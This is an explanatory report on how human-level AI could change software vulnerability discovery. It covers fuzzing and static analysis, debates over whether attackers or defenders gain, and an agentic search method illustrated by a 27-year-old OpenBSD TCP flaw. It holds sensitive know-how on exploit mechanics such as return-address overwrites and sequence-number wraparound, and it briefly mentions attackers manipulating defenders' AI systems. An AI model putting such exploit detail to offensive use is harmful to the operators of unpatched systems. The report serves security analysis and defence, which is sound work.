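# What human-level AI means for finding software vulnerabilities

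## Software flaws, how they are found, and what human-level AI means here

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's messages or taking control of the machine. The *Vulnerabilities* page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) formally defines it as any weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data changes without permission) or availability (a service stops). Nearly all large programs contain bugs, but only some bugs are vulnerabilities. For decades, finding vulnerabilities was the work of a fairly small number of specialists and the tools they built. This report examines whether an AI roughly as good as those specialists, and no better, could do that work on any program, and what that would mean for the security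 of software already in use.

### One flaw from source code to fix

Consider an invented function in C, a language from the 1970s in which much operating-system and network software still exists.

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

This is source code, the form in which people write programs. The function sets aside a buffer, which is a 16-byte stretch of memory, then copies the input into it and prints a greeting. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the buffer has room for 15 characters plus that byte. "Ada" takes four bytes. A name of 40 characters takes 41, and the last 25 are written to memory beyond the buffer. This happens because `strcpy` copies everything up to and including the zero byte without checking whether it fits.

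A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. The translation discards much that would help a reader, such as the word `name`, which the processor doesn't need. The number 16 remains only in arithmetic on memory addresses. Vendors often strip out the remaining names and labels too. Anyone without the source code must then work out what the program does from the instructions, which is called reverse engineering.

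The overflow is dangerous because it can overwrite important data near the buffer. CVE Find's *CWE-121 Detail* (2006), an entry from a standard list of software weaknesses, gives the stored return address as the most prominent example. This is the address where the program continues once the current function has finished. Someone who supplies an overlong name may be able to choose the bytes that land there, and so choose what the program does next. An input built for that purpose is an exploit. The function has a vulnerability if names arrive from strangers over a network, but only an ordinary bug if every other part of the program already cuts names to 15 characters.

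Compilers can make the exploit harder without removing the flaw. GCVE's *CWE-121* lists compiler options that use a canary, a value placed next to the return address. The program checks this value before the function returns and stops if an overflow has changed it. With this kind of protection, called a mitigation, the copying is still wrong and a long name still causes a crash, but the attacker cannot gain control as easily. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some mitigations constrain the program only while it runs and do not appear in the vulnerable code. Someone reading the source may therefore find a flaw without learning how hard it is to exploit.

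The fix is one line before the copy, `if (strlen(input) >= sizeof name) return;`, which rejects any name that does not fit. Real cases are often this simple. *Characterizing Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities in Large C/C++ Projects* examined 159 vulnerable pieces of code from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and the virtual-machine software Xen, and traced most of the overflows to a missing or incorrect check.

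A fix to the source code protects a machine only once the updated software is installed on it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of vulnerability research, sets out the usual order of events. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, the maintainers triage the report (check whether it is genuine, new and serious) and then write, test and release a patch, and the operators of each system install it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the details private for a fixed time, commonly 90 days, so that the maintainers can release the fix first. The flaw usually also receives a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about, though people also use the word for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Once the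 flaw is public and fixed, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still use against any machine that lacks the update.

The greeting function has a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Languages such as Python and Rust prevent most of these flaws by design, while C and C++ largely leave memory safety to the programmer. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws account for more than 70% of the vulnerabilities reported in the Chrome browser, Android and Apple's operating systems, and for about a third of all CVE records. Other vulnerabilities are logic flaws. Suppose a website emails a code to anyone who wants to reset a password, and the program checks that the code is valid but not which account it belongs to. A user could then reset a stranger's password. This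 flaw causes no crash or invalid memory access, and writing the program in Rust would not prevent it.

### How people searched before language models

Long before language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, the basic method of finding flaws was to read the code. A reviewer finds the places where outside data enters a program, follows the data through, and asks at each step what the programmer took for granted. A person can find any kind of flaw this way, including the password-reset mistake, because a person can usually guess what rule the code should enforce even if nobody wrote it down. But reviewers get tired, large programs run to millions of lines, and a flaw may arise from two pieces of code that different people reviewed years apart. Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, bring in more reviewers. However, they pay for flaws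 found rather than code checked, so reviewers tend to focus on well-paid targets, and a month without reports could mean either that the code is sound or that nobody read it.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts of the code. A fuzzer would quickly find the overflow in the greeting function, since any name of 16 characters or more triggers it. False alarms are rare because a crash is good evidence of a flaw. But a fuzzer can only find a flaw if it runs the faulty code under the conditions that trigger it. If a program first verifies a checksum, random inputs seldom reach the code after that check. One flaw in the study by Hassler and colleagues appeared only on 32-bit systems, and none of the fuzzers triggered it because they ran on 64-bit machines. Fuzzing would not find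 the password-reset flaw unless someone first wrote a test that defined the correct behaviour.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest tools search for suspicious patterns, and more elaborate ones trace how data moves or simulate possible paths through the program. These tools can cover code that no test has reached, but they produce many warnings about harmless code.

Hassler and colleagues compared fuzzing and static analysis on seven open-source programs into which the makers of a benchmark had put back 112 known flaws. Thirteen fuzzers, each run ten times for 48 hours, found 43 of the flaws between them. The best single fuzzer found 37, so running more fuzzers added little. Five static analysers produced more than 44,000 reports. Two of the researchers read the 424 reports that fell in the affected functions, and only 35 described the known flaw closely enough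 for a reviewer to recognise it. Those 35 reports covered 12 flaws. An automatic comparison had credited the analysers with 40 flaws, 30 of which no fuzzer had found, which made the two methods look almost perfectly complementary. Even if the fuzzers found none of the 12 flaws confirmed by hand, the tools together missed at least 57 of the 112. The benchmark also made detection easier for the fuzzers, because it contains markers that register a flaw as soon as an input triggers it, whereas in ordinary use a fuzzer depends on an imperfect crash detector.

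The greeting function shows how a static analyser can go wrong. Flawfinder, one of the five, searches for risky library functions such as `strcpy` without analysing whether the program has checked the length, so it would flag the function both before and after the fix. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, looked for this kind of failure on a much larger scale by running three widely used analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half vulnerable and half fixed. For a vulnerable and a fixed snapshot drawn at random, the chance that the vulnerable one had more warnings (counting ties as half) was between 49.5% and 52.6%, depending on the tool and version, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

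Counting warnings is a crude test because a large, untidy file can produce many warnings that hide a correct one. But the tools also did poorly on closer inspection. Among the cases where performance had fallen most sharply over time, only 6 of 39 warnings from one analyser and 2 of 620 from another touched a line that the repair had changed. Some defects were missed because the tools' rules did not describe them, and others because the code was never analysed. With the third tool, 79% of the cases involved parsing problems or timeouts, although every run reported success. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found that developers claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability with only 11.8% of them, though some of the other developers may never have tried to show it.

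### Why no method can find every flaw

Better tools can narrow these gaps but cannot close them. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

A perfect detector of buffer overflows cannot exist. Suppose someone had one. For any program P, they could build a larger program that first runs P inside a simulator that cannot overflow and then, if P finishes, overflows a buffer on purpose. The larger program overflows exactly when P finishes, so they could use the detector to determine, for any P, whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

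Real computers have finite memory, so a complete check is possible in principle, but the number of cases grows too quickly for it to be practical. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2<sup>40</sup> paths, more than a trillion.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always right about every program. It does not make any particular flaw impossible to find, or prevent a proof that a particular program is free of overflows. People can also restrict the programs they write, as memory-safe languages do, so that a simple check is enough. A tool for unrestricted programs has to miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. As CSET observes, this limit also applies to AI.

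Lbath and colleagues point out that researchers can check every flaw a system reports, but nobody knows how many it missed in real software. Detection rates like those above always cover only flaws that someone had already found.

### What human-level means

Most published definitions of human-level AI use an ordinary person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, and explicitly excludes the combined expertise of all such adults. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks. Neither standard is much use here, because the median adult cannot find a flaw in an operating system.

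Human-level AI here therefore means a system with general ability that does this work about as well as skilled human specialists. Given the same program, the same tools and enough time, the system is right about as often as a specialist and finds flaws of about the same difficulty. A specialist could have found any flaw the system finds, and could follow the finding once shown it. This restricts the definition only somewhat, because most new discoveries, according to CSET, are variants of known types of flaw. The definition stretches the word "human" in one respect. Hardly anyone is expert in both web browsers and car firmware, so a system that was expert in everything would have broader expertise than any individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two main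 categories.

Such a system could differ from a person in more than quality of insight. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a mind that thinks better, one that thinks faster, and a group that achieves more through its numbers. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, lists speed (10 to 100 times human) and the number of copies (millions) as separate properties of powerful AI. Cost matters alongside speed because it affects how much code is worth examining. Copying has no real human counterpart. As Genewein and colleagues note, one can duplicate an AI together with its memory, so an AI that has spent a week learning a program can become a thousand copies that all know it.

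Suppose a specialist can carefully read 1,000 lines of code a day. A program of 30 million lines would take that specialist 30,000 working days, or about 120 years. No company assembles ten thousand specialists to read one program, but ten thousand copies of an AI system with only the specialist's skill and speed would finish in three days.

Running many copies also helps find hard flaws. If a single attempt has probability *p* of finding a certain flaw, then *n* independent attempts find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A flaw that one attempt in a hundred would catch is 99.3% likely to be found in 500 attempts. More copies do not help if *p* is zero, and identical copies share blind spots, so their attempts are not really independent. Some flaws span many components, which makes the work of finding them hard to divide among copies. Someone also has to tell the real flaws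 from the false reports. A crash confirms the flaw in the greeting function, but checking a report of the password-reset flaw always takes judgement.

One may object that ten thousand tireless experts together are already a superintelligence, even if each is only human-level. Bostrom calls this *collective superintelligence*, which the EA Forum's entry defines as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. *From AGI to ASI* finds it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster human-level copies would amount to superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and argues that replication alone might take an AI trained to imitate people beyond human capabilities.

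The objection seems right about the largest cases, but it is weaker for a few thousand copies searching code. Genewein and colleagues themselves reserve "superintelligence" for a system that, on virtually all tasks, reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a problem. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) likewise separates an AI's individual competence from what it gains by cooperation, so it allows for a system that is formidable in large numbers even though each copy is ordinary.

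This report uses "human-level" to describe the quality of a single copy's work, and "superintelligent" only for insight beyond that of any specialist. It treats speed, cost and number of copies separately, so "human-level" can sound modest for a system whose total output no human institution could match. The distinction is useful because quality determines whether such a system can do the specialist's work at all, while the effect on software already installed around the world depends at least as much on how fast and cheaply the system works, how many copies run, and who runs them.

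## Three views of what human-level AI does to software security

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and had written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly and instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement intensified an existing debate about whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, who include everyone who writes, maintains or operates software.

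Some specialists expect defenders to gain in the end. Others expect attackers to gain first, perhaps for years. A third group thinks less will change than AI companies claim.

### Defenders gain in the end

Anthropic's own security testers and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are prominent holders of this view. Their case goes roughly as follows.

1. The general ability that lets an AI exploit flaws also lets it find and repair them, so both sides get the tool.
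2. Defenders can use the tool in ways that attackers cannot, because they hold the source code and can search a program before releasing it.
3. One fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it.
4. A program has a finite number of flaws, and an AI as good as the best human researchers can find all those that a human attacker could find.
5. Fuzzing also helped attackers at first, but defenders gained more from it over time.

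Conclusion: once defenders have worked through the flaws in existing software, it will be more secure than it was before AI.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at Anthropic to support the first premise. The model's ability to write exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, not from training specifically for that purpose, and the same improvements made it better at patching. A developer of human-level AI would therefore find it hard to build a model that can patch vulnerabilities but not exploit them.

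Holding the source code is an advantage mainly for companies that keep it secret. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source code because anyone can read it. He also believes that AI will soon find flaws in commercial products using only the shipped copy. Searching for flaws before release seems a more durable advantage, because customers don't have to install fixes for flaws that developers have already removed. Carlini and colleagues expect much of the long-term benefit to come from these pre-release searches.

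Schneier points out that finding a flaw also has a more lasting benefit for defenders, who can patch the code and deny the flaw to attackers forever, than for attackers, who can use it only until someone else finds and fixes it.

The argument's main historical precedent is fuzzing. When developers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers did. But fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project now devotes significant resources to running them on important open-source software. This is probably because maintainers can run a fuzzer on each new version and fix whatever crashes, while an attacker has to do further work on a crash before it is useful.

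Fuzzing is a suggestive but fairly weak precedent. A person still has to write an exploit for a bug that a fuzzer finds, whereas Mythos Preview could write its own exploits. Fuzzing also did not put defenders ahead. Mozilla uses it heavily and still describes software security up to 2026 as favouring attackers. A tool can help defenders more than attackers while attackers keep the overall advantage.

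Exploit kits have a less encouraging history. Criminals with little skill once rented them to attack browsers in bulk. According to Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, these attacks became less profitable after the industry abandoned the browser plug-ins they relied on, such as Java and Flash. Defenders did not overcome the kits by making better use of them. An AI that both finds flaws and exploits them does the work of a fuzzer and an exploit kit, so it is hard to know which history it will follow.

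Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published after an early version of Mythos Preview had searched Firefox, makes a bolder argument. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the argument's central claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. According to Mozilla, browser makers had long considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw. They aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to use one casually because doing so might reveal it.

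Mozilla attributes the advantage attackers have long had to the gap between the flaws machines can find and those only people can find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defenders use automatic tools to find and remove 80 of them. An attacker can then pay an expert to spend six months looking for any one of the other 20, while the defenders would have to pay for enough expert time to find them all. If an AI can find all 100 cheaply, the defenders can use it to find any flaw the attacker's expert could. Mozilla therefore argues that making every flaw cheap to find removes the attackers' long-term advantage.

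This reasoning applies especially well to an AI at human level. If each new model could find flaws that no person and no earlier model could, the gap would keep reopening, and whoever had the newest model would benefit. Mozilla does not expect that. It has seen no flaw from the model that an elite researcher could not have found, and it notes that people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it. But it warns in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the number of difficult flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them. Even if defenders did find every flaw, as Mozilla hopes, they could not be sure they had, because they cannot tell from a search whether it missed any.

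Carlini and colleagues are more cautious about timing than Mozilla. They expect defenders to benefit more than attackers once security reaches a new equilibrium, but they think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. They expect a tumultuous transition even if the companies are careful. They write that attacks have kept the same basic form for about twenty years and that AI could upset that stability. They advise software makers to release fixes sooner and users to install them faster.

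On 29 April, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox has a large security team and can send out a new version within weeks. Many other programs have neither advantage, and the argument that AI favours attackers starts with those programs.

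### Attackers gain, perhaps for years

The case for attackers also starts from the fact that both sides get the tool.

1. Attackers can use almost any AI skill that helps defenders, and the skill will spread to them.
2. AI makes the search for flaws cheap at once, but repair stays slow because people must still test and install each fix.
3. Defenders have to find every important flaw, while attackers need only one that the defenders missed.
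4. Each published fix shows attackers what was wrong with the version that many people are still running.
5. Much software gets its updates late or never.

Conclusion: attackers gain more than defenders until repair catches up with discovery, which could take years.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) set out most of these premises a year before the Mythos announcement. It predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but doesn't say how long that is. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza, also warns of a "critical window of risk" and gives no date for its end. The slowest repairs could make this window last for years, since a device that never receives an update stays vulnerable for as long as it runs.

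Guo and colleagues call a skill that helps both attackers and defenders an equivalence class. Writing a test input that demonstrates a flaw helps a maintainer confirm a report, but it also helps an attacker build an exploit. Reverse engineering helps a defender analyse a suspicious program and an attacker understand a target. Even a system that installs patches automatically could be used to install malicious software. These examples show only that both sides improve. The argument that AI favours attackers also needs a reason why the same improvement helps them more.

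One such reason is that mistakes usually do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacker whose attempt fails can adjust it and try again, while a defender who installs a faulty fix may stop a hospital's computers from working. An AI-written attack that works on only one machine in a hundred would still take over 10,000 machines if used against a million, but no responsible operator would accept an AI-written fix that broke the same share. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability, and that current AI offers more scale than reliability. A more reliable AI would reduce the attackers' advantage, and one as dependable as a good specialist might remove much of it.

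Another reason is that defenders have more to cover. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says attackers can choose where to search, while defenders must cover all the systems they inherit. If AI gave defenders an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 flaws, they would have about a 0.6% chance of finding them all.

That arithmetic makes attackers look better off than they are, because they still have to find one of the few remaining flaws, and they may need more than one. Firefox runs each website in a restricted process called a sandbox, so an attacker often has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once is truer of a cheap camera without such layers than of a modern browser.

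Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that attackers and defenders might find different flaws in the same program, because an AI's search involves chance. Defenders could then repair many flaws without fixing the ones attackers have found, even if they outspent the attackers on the search. How much this matters depends on how complete the searches are. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, defenders will probably not know about most of the ones attackers have found. If defenders find nearly all the flaws, they will find most of the attackers' too, as Mozilla expects.

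A published fix protects those who install it, but it also gives attackers a hint about how to attack everyone else. Anyone who reads the one-line fix to the greeting function, for example, learns that the old version accepted overlong names. With closed software, attackers can compare the old and new binaries instead. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the end, but their results directly support this argument. Their model built exploits from only a CVE number and a reference to the code change, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw.

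The hint matters because not everyone updates at once. Organisations often delay updates because a faulty one can break the systems they depend on, and Schneier notes that many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them. Some cannot be patched at all. Faster discovery could therefore make the owners of such devices less safe, even as it improves the code that manufacturers ship next. Maintainers may also be unable to write fixes fast enough. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, some open-source developers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that AI changes a defender's position only if the defender can handle the findings and ship fixes; otherwise, the defender mostly just learns about problems sooner.

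The two camps also disagree about what happens when exploits become cheaper. Groups that had exploits for flaws unknown to the maintainers used to guard them and use them sparingly. DeSouza expects lower prices to end that restraint and lead to mass attacks, including more ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to Guo and colleagues, attackers strike when they expect an attack to bring in more than it costs. An attack that would bring in $5,000 is not worth preparing for $20,000 but is worth preparing for $500, so lower costs make small organisations targets. Mozilla instead expects cheap discovery to eliminate attackers' supply of unknown flaws. Both effects could occur in the same year, and which is larger would depend on who searches a program first and how quickly its users update.

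A head start would help defenders, but supporters of this view doubt it can last long. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that Mythos is one example of a class of capability that is likely to spread. It cites a similar OpenAI model and work by the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. DeSouza calls wider availability inevitable.

Yet Guo and colleagues think the balance may gradually shift toward defenders as they get early access to new models, generate and check patches automatically, and prove more of their software secure. DeSouza writes that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever. But Guo and colleagues argue that rapid AI progress could uncover many new vulnerabilities before defenders have dealt with the previous ones. Defenders would have a better chance of clearing the backlog if AI abilities stayed near the human level than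 if they kept improving well past it, in which case one difficult transition might follow another.

### Less changes than claimed

The third case accepts that AI can find flaws but questions how much this matters.

1. Software has always contained far more flaws than attackers use, so attackers were seldom short of them.
2. Most break-ins start with a stolen password, a deceptive message, a badly protected service or a flaw that already has a fix.
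3. Finding more unknown flaws does little to change those routes, whoever finds them.
4. AI companies have an interest in impressive results and choose which ones to publish, so their figures probably exaggerate the change.

Conclusion: most organisations will face much the same dangers as before, and their security will depend on much the same precautions.

Elze, writing for the security company TrustedSec, gives the fullest version of the first three premises. He argues that a typical ransomware group needs access and does not care how elegant the method is, so it can buy a password or trick an employee. In his view, a flaw matters only if attackers can reach it in a real system and consider it worth the effort and expense, so an unlimited supply of flaws was never the issue. Many flaws are useful only to someone already inside the network. He cites the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities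 kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is much smaller than the list of all known flaws.

Elze gives card theft as an example. For years, criminals broke into retailers' networks and copied card numbers from the memory of payment terminals. Elze says the thefts declined after chip cards and stronger encryption made the stolen data less useful, and that better detection of intruders had not ended them. He expects something similar with AI, with the industry changing its systems until the new attacks are no longer worthwhile.

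SecurityWeek illustrates the second premise with figures from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. Attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 32% of the report's cases, so most of these break-ins began another way, but exploits were still the most common single method.

A more serious problem with the claim that attackers were never short of flaws is that they may have left most known flaws alone because turning each one into a working attack took too much skilled labour. If AI greatly reduces that labour, their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next. Elze partly accepts this. He considers Mythos a real advance and expects AI to speed up attacks on known flaws in particular, which makes slow patching more dangerous. He writes that many organisations have relied on attackers' inefficiency more than they admit. He rejects both the idea that nothing has changed and the idea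 that zero-day attacks are now the average organisation's main problem.

Other sceptics also doubt the publicity more than the ability itself. *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development* (Garrison, 2026) introduces a discussion in which the security researcher Marcus Hutchins is sceptical of the hype, while another guest sees consequences far beyond cybersecurity.

Schneier often criticizes AI companies' figures, but he does not fully hold the third view. In his 13 April post, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement a publicity exercise but wrote that the people panicking about its implications were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. He also thought defenders had a temporary advantage, because it is easier for an AI to find a flaw so it can be fixed than to find it and build an attack. He expected that advantage to shrink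 as stronger models became public.

Four days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, Schneier (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reported how often human experts agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model's unfiltered output described flaws that did not exist. Without the second figure, outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical, or how much work experts had to do to sort the results.

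In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data because the company had reported many flaws but almost none had been patched, and he objected that it would not release the details. He still welcomed the discoveries and accepted that some of the flaws were dangerous.

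The June post does not compare models, but in April Schneier had pointed out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This is relevant evidence, though it is easier to reproduce a discovery after someone has announced it than to make it first. If cheap public models can do the same work, Anthropic's model is less special, but many more people can already do it, so there is little reason to expect less change.

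On 2 November, Schneier responded to a social media comment claiming that 3% of all critical software flaws ever recorded had come to light in the previous month. The commenter asked whether readers realised how insane that was, and Schneier answered, "Yes. It is a new world out there" (Schneier 2026, *AI Vulnerability Finding*). He was reacting to the volume of discoveries. In his reply he did not withdraw his criticism of Anthropic's data or say whether attackers or defenders would benefit.

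### Where the views agree and differ

The first two views seem to conflict largely because they describe different periods. Carlini and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and deSouza all expect a dangerous transition and think defenders could be better off after it. They differ in emphasis and in how confident they are about that later period. There is still real disagreement about how long the transition will last and how much harm attackers can do before it ends.

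The two views can also both be true, but of different software. Schneier expects AI to favour the defenders of new programs, because developers can find and fix flaws before release, but he is less sure about old ones. A browser that updates itself might become very hard to attack while a factory controller from the same year remains an easy target. Schneier and Lie argue that language models work best on code like that in their training data, and so may miss flaws in unusual software such as medical devices or regional banking systems. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for that weakness, while its owners might lack both the expertise and access to the best models.

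Elze is mostly describing how most organisations are attacked today. His account is compatible with a future in which software has few flaws. Schneier expects attackers in that future to target users instead, which would make stolen passwords and deception even more important. Elze's account fits less well with deSouza's prediction of mass zero-day attacks, because such attacks would change which dangers an ordinary organisation should worry about first.

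Schneier's essay on instant software lists several unknowns that could decide the outcome. They include how well AI can find flaws without source code, whether it will learn to write secure code, how quickly people can produce and install reliable fixes, and how many subtle flaws exist. He adds that attackers might manipulate the defenders' own AI systems, a danger deSouza also raises. The table lists the main premises on which the three views differ.

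| Question in dispute | Defenders gain in the end | Attackers gain, perhaps for years | Less changes than claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders find nearly all the flaws in a program? | Yes, if people can still understand the code | Not before attackers find some that defenders missed | It matters little, because attackers use only a few |
| Can repair keep up with discovery? | Eventually, with help from AI | Not soon, and never for some devices | It was already too slow before AI |
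| Did a shortage of exploits hold attackers back? | Yes, and cheap discovery will reduce their supply | Yes, and cheap exploits will bring more attacks | Seldom, because they had easier ways in |
| Will defenders keep a head start? | Long enough to secure the most important software | No, because the ability will spread | It helps little if they leave known flaws open |
| Are AI companies' published results typical? | Broadly yes | Close enough to require urgent action | Probably not |

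## Whether AI can find unknown flaws by reading source code

Proponents of all three views accept that AI can find flaws nobody has reported. This ability is recent. In 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues, language models mostly carried out single steps in searches that people had designed, such as writing a fuzzing test. By mid-2025, some agents (language models that work in a loop, reading files, running tools and acting on the results) could search a whole program without help. In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview and a simple method to carry out the best-documented search of this kind.

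### How an agent searches a program

The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment without internet access. The search then has six steps.

1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5.
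2. Each agent gets one file to concentrate on, starting with the highest-ranked, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability.
3. The agent reads the code and forms a guess, for example that a certain length can exceed the size of a buffer.
4. It runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if that helps, and then revises or drops the guess.
5. It either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and supplies an input that demonstrates it.
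6. Another agent reads the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important.

A human reviewer works in much the same way. Ranking the files directs spending to those most likely to contain flaws. Giving each agent a different file stops hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, which partly offsets the tendency of identical copies to reason in similar ways. The final check removes real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

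Running the program matters because language models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist. For memory-safety flaws, a tool can check whether the flaw is real. AddressSanitizer, the best known, builds extra checks into a program and stops it with a report as soon as it touches memory it should not. An overflow that never happens produces no such report. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports from an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all proved correct.

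Even a confirmed crash may not be a vulnerability. *REVELIO*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an AI search system that reports only what such a tool has confirmed. They still set aside 16 of the crashes it found as ordinary bugs, because errors of that type seldom have serious security consequences.

No comparable tool exists for logic flaws. To a machine, resetting a stranger's password looks like any other successful reset.

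Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They say it found several ways to log in without a password or to become an administrator without an account. They accept that they cannot check such findings nearly as well as memory errors, and in April they could give no details because the flaws were still unfixed. Public examples have since appeared. By November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws found by its models listed one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that gave administrator rights to people who had not logged in. Most of the dashboard's public records still concern memory errors.

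### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in code that OpenBSD's developers had added in 1998. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections.

The code implements part of TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to deliver data complete and in order. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. Originally, a receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the beginning, so the sender might have to resend everything from a lost packet onward. An extension called selective acknowledgement lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes.

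The sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. Suppose OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, 11 to 14. When another acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the holes that the new range covers. If the new range leaves a new gap further on, the code adds a hole to the end of the list.

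The developers checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but forgot to check the start. This seems harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

They also overlooked what happens if one acknowledgement deletes the only hole and adds a new one. The code attaches a new hole to the last one in the list. If the list has just become empty, the code writes to an address that does not exist, and the machine crashes. This seems harmless too, because no ordinary starting number for the range would allow both steps. To delete the hole, the range must start at or before the start of the hole. To add another, it must start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the hole.

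TCP's sequence numbers, however, have 32 bits and wrap around, so the number after 4,294,967,295 is 0. OpenBSD checked which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are less than half the range apart, as genuine ones always are.

A circle of 16 numbers shows the problem. A number counts as after another if it is 1 to 7 steps ahead, and as before it if it is 8 to 15 steps ahead. Suppose the hole starts at 3 and the highest acknowledged byte is 6. The number 11 counts as before 3, because it is eight steps ahead of 3, and as after 6, because it is five steps ahead of 6. A range that starts at 11 therefore meets both conditions. The code didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could send such a number and cause the supposedly impossible crash.

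A reviewer who noticed only one of these mistakes could reasonably have left it alone. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to connect the mistakes and remember that the comparison fails for numbers far apart. The flaw would also have been hard to find by random testing. If the hole starts 4,000 bytes before the highest acknowledged byte, only about one starting number in a million meets both conditions.

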